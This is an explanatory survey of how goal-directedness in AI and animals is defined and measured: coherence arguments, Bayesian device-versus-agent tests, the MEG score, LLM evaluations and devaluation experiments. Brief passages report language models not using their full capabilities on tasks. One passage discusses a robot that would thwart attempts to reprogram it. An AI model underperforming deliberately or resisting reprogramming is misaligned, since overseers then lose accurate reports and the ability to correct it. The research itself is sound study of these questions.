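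Grace's own reply is that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while the practical question is what is likely. She supposes that the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has real preferences that conflict. An outsider can still find a utility function that Alex's twitches maximise, but the conflict remains, and if Alex can notice it and change, the twitching will change too. She compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still for now, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

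In a more practical example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Some utility function assigns the highest value to this sequence of choices. But if the program actually prefers good memberships and saving money, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

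Grace expects such corrections to be modest. A creature that is indifferent to trading a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. Because it now wastes less, it is better at pursuing what it already wanted. Grace admits that she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, that humans have remained incoherent despite it, and that it may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences.

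A simple system can't revise itself, but Grace also mentions pressure from a system's makers. Suppose a heater runs whenever a room is below 21 degrees, and an air conditioner in the same room runs whenever it is above 20. At 20.5 degrees, both run all day. This behaviour would score perfectly on a utility function tailored to it, but the owner has to pay for the electricity and will soon adjust one of the dials.

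The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, but she explains a preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again describes behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. Ngo compared utility to health points in computer games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor would not learn how livers work by trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible.

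Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a system of health points would still help greatly in deciding which patients to treat first, and Ngo agreed that it would be good if it worked. This concession favours Dennett, because his test is only whether goals help us to predict a system. Ngo's objection is stronger against the idea that a utility function describes something inside the system.

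Grace and Shah ended up close to agreement. They distinguished weakly having goals, meaning having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having goals, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments may explain why a system with weak goals would come to have strong ones, but not why an intelligent system must have any goals. Grace later summarised the debate in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah said the summary looked good to him.

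### Comparing devices with agents

Orseau and colleagues offer a way to tell weak goals from no goals at all by turning Dennett's test into a calculation. They treat a system as something that takes inputs and gives outputs, and compare two ways to predict the outputs. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description specifies a goal and predicts that the system will take the best actions for reaching it, allowing for some mistakes.

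The observer starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, and gives each entry a weight. The weights in each list add up to 1. Let M_d be the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to the system's actual outputs.

M_d = the sum, over all devices, of (weight of the device) × (probability it gives to the outputs)

M_g is the same sum over all agents. If the observer starts out thinking that "device" and "agent" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

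P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Suppose the mouse sees the cheese five times on the left and five times on the right, and steps towards it every time. The only agent on the list wants the cheese and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If all mistake rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely in advance, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is 1/11. The device is a table with a separate row for each position of the cheese, and the observer knows nothing in advance about either row. Five identical steps in one row have a chance of 1/6, so the whole sequence has a chance of 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or about 0.77. The agent is more probable because one goal accounts for the steps in both rows.

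If the mouse instead steps left all ten times, M_d is still 1/36, but M_g falls to 1/2772, because the agent would have to make exactly five mistakes. The probability of "device" is then about 0.99. If the mouse took only one step for each position of the cheese, and both steps were towards it, the probability of "agent" would be 0.57, so a very short record is weak evidence for either description.

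Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld containing four coloured balloons and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. Their devices respond only to the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the balloons). This gives 24 situations and about 10^14 possible tables, whereas there are only four agents, one for each balloon. They report results as negative log likelihoods (minus the natural logarithm of M_d or M_g). A lower number means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

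| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

For the random moves, the difference is 144.11 − 141.64 = 2.47. The odds in favour of "device" are e^2.47, or about 11.8 to 1, so its probability is 11.8 / 12.8, or about 0.92. But neither description fits random behaviour well. An observer who gave each direction a probability of one quarter at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than both. The method assumes that the system is one or the other, so it can give a fairly high probability to the better of two bad descriptions.

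The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed to reach the blue balloon, but the evidence that it is an agent is stronger for this trip than for the direct trip to the magenta balloon, by 11.49 points to 6.85. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The probability therefore measures how confident an observer should be that there is a goal, and a system can score highly while pursuing its goal badly. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, using maximum entropy goal-directedness.

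In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. Describing the triangle as a device scored 64.49. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, because half the journey looked like a long series of mistakes. The lower score clearly favoured the device description. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability at step t of 1/(t + 1), so that a change becomes less likely over time. The agent description's score fell to 30.30, so the triangle was now clearly classed as an agent.

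This result is sensible because people often change their minds on the way somewhere. But if goals could change at every step without penalty, an agent description could fit almost any path, and the triviality objection would apply again. The method avoids this because each change of goal lowers the path's probability under the agent description.

The list of devices has a similar problem. In theory, it could include every possible computer program, with shorter programs getting more weight. Some of those programs would contain a planner and a goal, so a device description could predict anything an agent description can, though its program would have to be longer to include the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against those with a hidden planner. This fits Dennett's idea that we use the intentional stance because other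 methods take too much work.

### How much depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that an observer has to make first. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these conditions requires a choice.

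Whether a person's boundary includes the stick they are holding depends on what they are doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same input. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals as meaningless.

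The mouse example shows this kind of dependence. In the calculation above, the device needed two rows because the observer recorded the mouse's steps as "left" and "right". If the observer records them as "towards the cheese" and "away from it", the device needs only one row. It then assigns ten steps towards the cheese a probability of 1/11, exactly as the agent does, and the probability of "agent" drops from 0.77 to 0.5, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same.

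Some answers are still better than others. An observer would conclude that the triangle heading straight for the magenta balloon is an agent unless their prior odds against it were more than about 900 to 1. To conclude that the circling triangle is an agent, they would need prior odds of more than 200 million to 1 in favour. Changing the lists of descriptions can make a larger difference, but the observer can then check which list predicts better. In the goal-switching case, allowing the triangle to change goals improved the agent's score by more than 60 points.

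Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They argue that plausible frames can disagree about a system, but this doesn't show that the frames are equally good. They also say that they have no formal proof of their claim or precise definition of a frame, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. They mention one possible principle, choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, and think Dennett's view naturally leads to it.

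Dennett denied that it is subjective whether a system has goals. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles involved. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than engineers need it to predict thermostats, but he thought they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. A Martian who predicted each movement but didn't see what they have in common would overlook a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

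Describing behaviour in terms of goals works better for stockbrokers than for lecterns. Dennett dismissed the lectern because we learned nothing new by attributing desires to it, but what people already know varies. A firmer reason is that "It stays where it is" is shorter than any description in which the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, and predicts just as well for Martians as for us.

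Dennett also accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a system's behaviour equally well, and that there would then be no fact about which set it has. He thought this hardly ever happens with people, because their behaviour is so varied. It can happen very often with a mouse on a small board. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's reward function from its behaviour, has the same difficulty.

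### Predictions in new conditions

A description can fit everything a system has done and still be wrong about what it will do next. The balloons in the gridworld never move, and the agents' goals are in effect positions on the board. The triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon might be trying to reach the balloon or that square. Both goals give its path exactly the same probability, so the strong evidence that the triangle is an agent doesn't help predict what it would do if somebody moved the balloon. Similarly, nobody could tell from the training behaviour of the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied whether it would later head for the cheese or the corner.

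In the gridworld, the experimenter can also choose the triangle's moves. If the experimenter steers it directly to a balloon, the triangle will look like an agent, even if nothing in it determines where it would go by itself.

Defenders of Dennett can answer that he asked for reliable prediction over a wide range of behaviour, so a goal that stops predicting behaviour in new conditions was never the right one to ascribe. This answer is consistent with his definition but makes it harder to apply, because anyone who ascribes a goal then needs a reason to expect that it will keep predicting what the system does.

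Dennett argued that a system's design gives us reason to expect it to act sensibly. We can expect this of an animal in conditions like those in which it evolved, and of a chess computer when it plays chess. Outside those conditions, that reason no longer applies. He made a similar point about the design stance using an alarm clock. Anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the dial, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a guide to Dennett's view for AI safety researchers, applies the point to AI systems and suggests that knowing a system's mechanism is the best way to predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs.

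Suppose somebody puts a hot lamp beside a thermostat's sensor in a room that is at 15 degrees. If the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20, we would expect the heating to come on, but it will stay off because the sensor is warm. We can still attribute that goal to the thermostat by saying that it falsely believes the room is warm, and Dennett allows for false beliefs. But to predict that belief in advance, we would have to know where the sensor is and how it works.

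## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

MacDermott and colleagues measure how strongly a system pursues a goal with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An observer proposes a goal, and the score is how much better than chance that goal predicts the system's decisions. For example, someone who knows that a mouse wants cheese can predict nearly every step if the mouse always heads for the cheese, but will often be wrong if it wanders.

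### Calculating the score

The observer first chooses a utility function U. For the mouse with cheese on its left or right, U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The observer next works out what behaviour this goal predicts. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy can attain, which for the mouse means every level from −1 to +1. They include the lower levels because one wrong step would rule the goal out if the observer assumed that a mouse with this goal always reaches the cheese. At each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does.

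For example, a mouse that always goes left and a mouse that moves at random both get the cheese half the time, so both have an expected utility of 0. The second mouse's policy is more random, so it represents that level of expected utility. In general, the most random policy with expected utility u steps towards the cheese with probability (1 + u)/2, wherever the cheese is.

Finally, the observer checks how well each of these policies predicts the real system, takes the highest accuracy and subtracts the accuracy of pure chance.

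MEG = the maximum, over the most random policies π′ for U, of E[ the sum, over all decisions D, of log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over the situations and decisions that arise when the system follows its actual policy.

Suppose the mouse steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The policy that best predicts the mouse's steps also steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Chance gives each step a probability of 0.5, so its average log probability is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference between the two, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

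| Mouse | Expected utility | Average log probability of the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | +1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always left | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | −1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because the cheese doesn't help to predict it.

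The score measures the evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. Each point multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 2.7. Ten typical steps by the 0.8 mouse add up to 1.9 points, or odds of about 7 to 1. Ten steps by the mouse that always goes to the cheese give odds of 1,024 to 1.

For a single decision, the most random policies all give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). β describes how consistently the system pursues the goal. It is 0 for random behaviour, positive for a system that seeks the goal and negative for one that avoids it. For the 0.8 mouse, β is ln 2. In longer tasks, an algorithm works backwards from the last decision to calculate what each option is worth, then adjusts β until the predicted expected utility matches the system's own.

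### What affects the score

Multiplying all the utilities by 2, or adding 5 to each, leaves the MEG score unchanged. Doubling the utilities just halves the best β. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would predict that the mouse steps towards the cheese 88% of the time if the utilities are +1 and −1, but 98% of the time if they are +2 and −2. A mouse that always gets the cheese would then seem more goal-directed with the second pair, although both pairs express the same preference.

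A system scores zero for any goal about something it can't affect. A thermostat doesn't affect the temperature outdoors, so every policy has the same expected utility for any goal about that temperature. The most random policy switches the heating on or off with equal probability, so it predicts the thermostat's behaviour no better than chance.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random behaviour. This matters for alignment because otherwise a system that reliably prevents what people want gets the same score as one that reliably provides it.

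The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each one. A thermostat that chooses between on and off once a minute could score up to 998 in a day, while a mouse that takes one step can't score more than 0.69. The thermostat can score higher because it makes more decisions that could be evidence of a goal, which doesn't mean that it wants its temperature more than the mouse wants cheese.

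### Tests in a windy gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a gridworld with 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind carries it one square further up. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

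They calculated one score using this reward function and another without assuming they knew the goal. For the second, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behavior. They then tested policies that mixed the best moves with different proportions of random ones.

| Rate of random moves | Score for the actual reward function | Score for the best utility function found |
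|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become more random, as they should. But at 10% randomness, the actual reward function predicts the agent much worse than the one the network found. This is likely because the policies MEG uses for prediction make a mistake less often the more points it loses. An agent that sometimes moves at random will do so even beside a cliff, where these policies would rarely make a move that loses 10 points by falling off.

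In a second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy while the researchers made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. The score for the actual reward function fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Many policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. A system that pursues an easy goal perfectly can therefore get a low score.

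The score for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of just those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal it was actually optimal for. But the search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility function, so its results are best read as lower bounds. With one goal square, its scores averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward function.

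### Choosing what the goal can be about

The triviality objection was that any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function. MEG avoids this by letting the observer restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer getting it, prefer not getting it or be indifferent. The mouse that always steps left scores 0 on all three. If the utility function can depend on the steps, the same mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of stepping left. The twitching robot can get the maximum score for its own twitches, but it scores 0 for anything they don't affect.

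The drawback is that the observer has to know which variables matter. A content recommender might steadily push its users towards more extreme opinions, but an observer who recorded only how long they stayed on the site could give it a low score. A language model's text is its own action, so almost any consistent model would score highly if the observer measured only the text. The observer would have to measure something that the text affects, such as whether the reader buys a product.

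The score can also depend on how finely the observer divides the options. Suppose the observer records a quick step towards the cheese, a slow step towards it and a step away as three options. A mouse that always goes to the cheese now scores ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41, instead of 0.69, because random behaviour would reach the cheese two times in three. Relabelling "left" and "right" as "towards" and "away" does not change the score, although it did change the result of Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing devices with agents.

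MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures how much evidence of goals a set of variables provides, and that a system may have goals even if those variables provide no evidence of them. They also warn that the score applies only to the conditions in which the system has been running. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores, for example if a different first step takes them into different parts of a maze. An observer can't calculate the score from a recording of the system's behaviour alone, because they must be able to run other policies in the same environment.

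### Objections to behavioural measures

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. In their first example, a mouse walks around a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy for getting cheese is equally good there, so they say that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, but they reply that this doesn't show the mouse has no interest in cheese, because 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid.

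They are right about this, but it is consistent with MacDermott and colleagues' own reading of the score as evidence. A mouse searching an empty grid may well have a goal, like the chemists looking for an element that doesn't exist, and we can find out by putting cheese in the grid.

In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how one models the situation, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But for a given utility function, the score is zero whether the mouse reaches one state or several equally good ones, because the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. If the observer also allows for a preference between the routes, the mouse can score above zero for its route, which seems reasonable.

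Their question of whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese or any cheese is harder to answer. MEG helps when the two descriptions of the goal predict different behaviour. In CliffWorld, it distinguished a goal of four squares from a goal of only the nearest ones. The narrower goal scored higher even though the agent was optimal for the wider one, so the best-scoring description isn't always the goal a system was designed to pursue. When two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer tests, they get the same score, so MEG can show that the mouse is pursuing something without showing what it is.

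Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If both want to get there first, the best move for each depends on what the other does. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. They point out that the causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow loops like this. Some methods from game theory do, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

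One reply is to treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, there is no loop, and the algorithms only need to run different policies for the first mouse against the second. This gives a definite score, but only against that particular rival, so the observer has to recalculate it if the rival learns and changes its policy.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This is largely true of MEG, but the score isn't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables and the utility function will both give the 0.8 mouse a score of 0.19, whatever they think about its mind.

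### Unwilling or unable

The 0.8 mouse might not care much about cheese, or it might always follow its nose but have a nose that is wrong one time in five. An observer who records only where the cheese is will give both mice a score of 0.19. Similarly, a thermostat with a weak heater may do all it can by keeping the heating on throughout a freezing night, yet never get the room above 15 degrees, far below its target.

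In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these two causes of failure. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows.

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

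The idea also applies to systems simpler than language models. Suppose a system has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Picking two blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and always picking the tallest two gives 17.5 cm. Suppose also that the system can measure blocks only well enough to average 17 cm. If it actually averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm of the 2 cm it could gain over random picking, so its score is 0.75. If it averaged 17 cm, it would score 1, even though it wouldn't always pick the tallest two blocks.

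The difficulty is working out what a system would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts, and tested the models on each part separately. In the tower task, a model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. They asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task, adding these errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the simulated towers shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

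In another task, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required them to build the towers, but each action they chose had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these challenges.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most didn't make full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

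The scores differed from task performance. No model performed the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to what their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

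Many of the shortfalls were small. The forum post *GDM paper* puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95%, and GPT-4 above 70%. It points out that the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed when scores are already so close to the maximum, and that the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts.

It is also unclear how much of the shortfall comes from unwillingness. To test whether long conversations caused it, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But a model might be able to do every part and still be bad at combining them. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the largest Llama 3 model failed to combine steps in 39% of cases where it could do each step separately.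 Everitt and colleagues say their models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly knew that it should measure more, so inability to combine the steps is a poor explanation for its shortfall.

If the problem is motivation, encouragement should help. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. But even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouraging ones had mixed effects. These results are only modest evidence for anything like human motivation, because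 a model told there is no point in trying hard may be following an instruction to do less.

More recent agents also stop short, but not always because they are unwilling to continue. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of fairly easy-to-find items from software repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 often managed 50 items, but succeeded in only three of nine tasks per condition when the target was 100. In separate tests, the researchers prevented simpler agents from finishing early, but these agents still failed at most of the larger targets because they kept resubmitting items. A program that tracked their submissions raised their success rate to between 69% and 78%. Scoring every shortfall as unwillingness would have been a mistake, because these agents were losing track of what they had submitted.

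Another approach is to use tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. Any system that can compare the two numbers should take the blue pot, so choosing the red one suggests a preference for red. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference would lead it to choose red. Using tasks of this kind, they found that measuring both preferences and capabilities predicted language models' behaviour better than measuring either alone.

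Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found signs that one model had limited ability and was also drawn to something other than its assigned goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a fully visible gridworld. It chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more crowded, although the instruction stayed the same, which looks like a limit on ability. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. A measure that considered only the goal square would count these detours as random mistakes. Arghal and colleagues could spot the pattern because they had put the key there, but they doubted that behaviour alone was enough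 to identify a model's goals, so they also examined its internal states.

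## Goals as internal states that guide behaviour

Arghal and colleagues looked inside their model for signs of a goal. This makes sense if, as is commonly held in psychology and neuroscience, a system has a goal only when something inside it represents an outcome and steers its actions towards that outcome. According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, an action is goal-directed only if the agent knows what its actions bring about in its current situation and chooses among them using an internal representation of the outcome it desires. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two similar criteria, which *GOALIATH* summarises as belief (evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome) and desire (evidence that it wants the outcome).

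Imagine two mice that always step towards the cheese. One has only the two-row table of responses, while the other has a small map with the cheese marked on it and takes whichever step brings it closer to the mark. On a three-square board they make the same moves, so they score the same on any behavioural measure. On the internal view, only the mouse with the map has the goal of getting the cheese.

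### The robot that shoots blue things

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera across the scene and averages the colour values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue part of the scene, and carries on. Although its program contains nothing else, somebody watching the robot would probably say that its goal is to get rid of blue things, perhaps because a surgeon uses it to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye.

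Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot shoots at the hologram, which has no effect. It never shoots at the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to remove the blue. Next he fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot doesn't try to stop him or correct for the lens. It now shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone.

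One could adjust the goal to fit, for example to "minimise whatever the camera registers as blue, except in the case of holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting, or bending a curve through every data point so that it predicts nothing new. He thinks the robot isn't minimising anything, and calls it a "behavior-executor" because it carries out its program whether or not doing so serves any purpose. If there was a goal, such as killing terrorists who wear blue uniforms, it belonged to the government department that had the robot built. This is the idea of a derived goal again, with an added argument about prediction. The department would want the projector destroyed, so anyone who attributes that goal to the robot will wrongly predict what it does.

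One commenter objected that having a program doesn't rule out having a goal any more than being made of atoms does. On this view, the robot is a control system like a thermostat. It controls the number of blue objects, its target is zero, and firing the laser reduces the gap. If it meets blue objects that the laser can't destroy, it faces a disturbance too strong for it, like a thermostat in a house with the door left open in winter. Alexander answered that nothing in the program counts blue objects. He conceded that the robot has goals by the commenter's definition, but restated his claim to say that those goals depend on context and that the robot can't reflect on them. He still saw the robot as simply responding to a stimulus, since it sees blue and fires.

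The commenter replied that a thermostat taken off the wall is also just a stimulus-response device, since warming its sensor opens the switch. It works as a control system only in a room with a heater, where the switch affects what the sensor detects. Alexander accepted this for the thermostat but still classed the robot as a stimulus-response device. Yet the robot's actions also affect what it detects, since shooting a blue object removes the blue from view.

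Alexander sets a demanding standard for having a goal. He says a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to thwart a hacker who wanted to reprogram it to make cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. But a hungry dog would not try to stop a vet from giving it a drug that dulls its appetite, and we would still say it wants its dinner. The hologram is a better test, provided the system knows what a hologram is, because a person who had never heard of projectors might also keep shooting at the image.

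Alexander anticipates this by giving the robot a module with human-level intelligence and teaching it how projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram, but the module has no connection to the laser. One reader said that if the robot's program replaced their motor cortex, they would conclude that they had lost control of their body, not that they had begun to care about blue. Since the part of the robot that fires the laser can't use the module's knowledge, the case doesn't show that a robot able to use such knowledge would lack a goal.

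Another commenter, Wei Dai, proposed a variant that is a problem for the internal view. His robot behaves just like Alexander's, but it contains a model of the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and it chooses shots that leave fewer blue cells. The robot represents an outcome and acts to bring it about, but it would keep shooting at holograms because its model doesn't include projectors. An internal representation can therefore guide behaviour without making it more flexible. Dai also asks what the robot wants, given that the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells. One reply was that it wants fewer blue cells according to its own model, and that this may not correspond to any consistent goal in the real world.

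In his reply, *the blue minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong asks what we should say if the robot had been trained with rewards for blasting blue objects. It would then look like a badly designed machine for minimising blue. Alexander's verdict seems natural partly because he supplies the code and mentions no training.

### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. The presses look the same either way. In the 1980s, Dickinson and others began to distinguish between these explanations by changing how much the rat values the food.

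1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. With no lever present, the rat eats the same pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill.
3. The rat returns to the lever, and the experimenters count its presses without giving it any food.

The rat has never fallen ill after pressing the lever, so it can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Experimenters withhold the pellets in the last step because a rat that tasted them again after each press could gradually learn to stop pressing without combining the two.

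Dickinson found that trained rats pressed less after the food lost its value, which suggested that knowledge of the food controlled their behaviour. They didn't stop completely, and he speculated that the remaining presses were habits. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version of this experiment, in which mice had 45 minutes to fill up on a flavoured drink before the test. After limited training, they pressed significantly less if the drink was the flavour they had been earning than if it was a different one. The different flavour served as a control, because a full mouse might press less whatever it had drunk.

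A companion test, contingency degradation, changes the link between an action and its outcome. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, the experimenters start giving the animal the same food whether or not it presses, and the animal then presses less. *Hierarchical Action Control* counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to this change and to a change in the outcome's value.

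Passing these tests is more informative than failing them. An animal that keeps pressing may have formed a habit, or it may still want the food because the experimenters didn't make it unappealing enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits.

The method also works in mazes. A rat that has learned to turn right for food might be repeating a turn or heading for a place where it expects food. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that researchers can devalue the food to test whether the run is habitual or goal-directed. Devaluing the cheese would also distinguish the two gridworld mice if the one with the map can mark cheese as something to avoid, because the one with the table would still walk to it.

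### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues similarly define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other size would reduce the flow more, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By this definition, only the firm is an agent, even though the rock's size and the firm's price are both currently optimal.

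In a numerical example of the test, the mouse on ice originally slips a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

| Conditions | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse slips the opposite way with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

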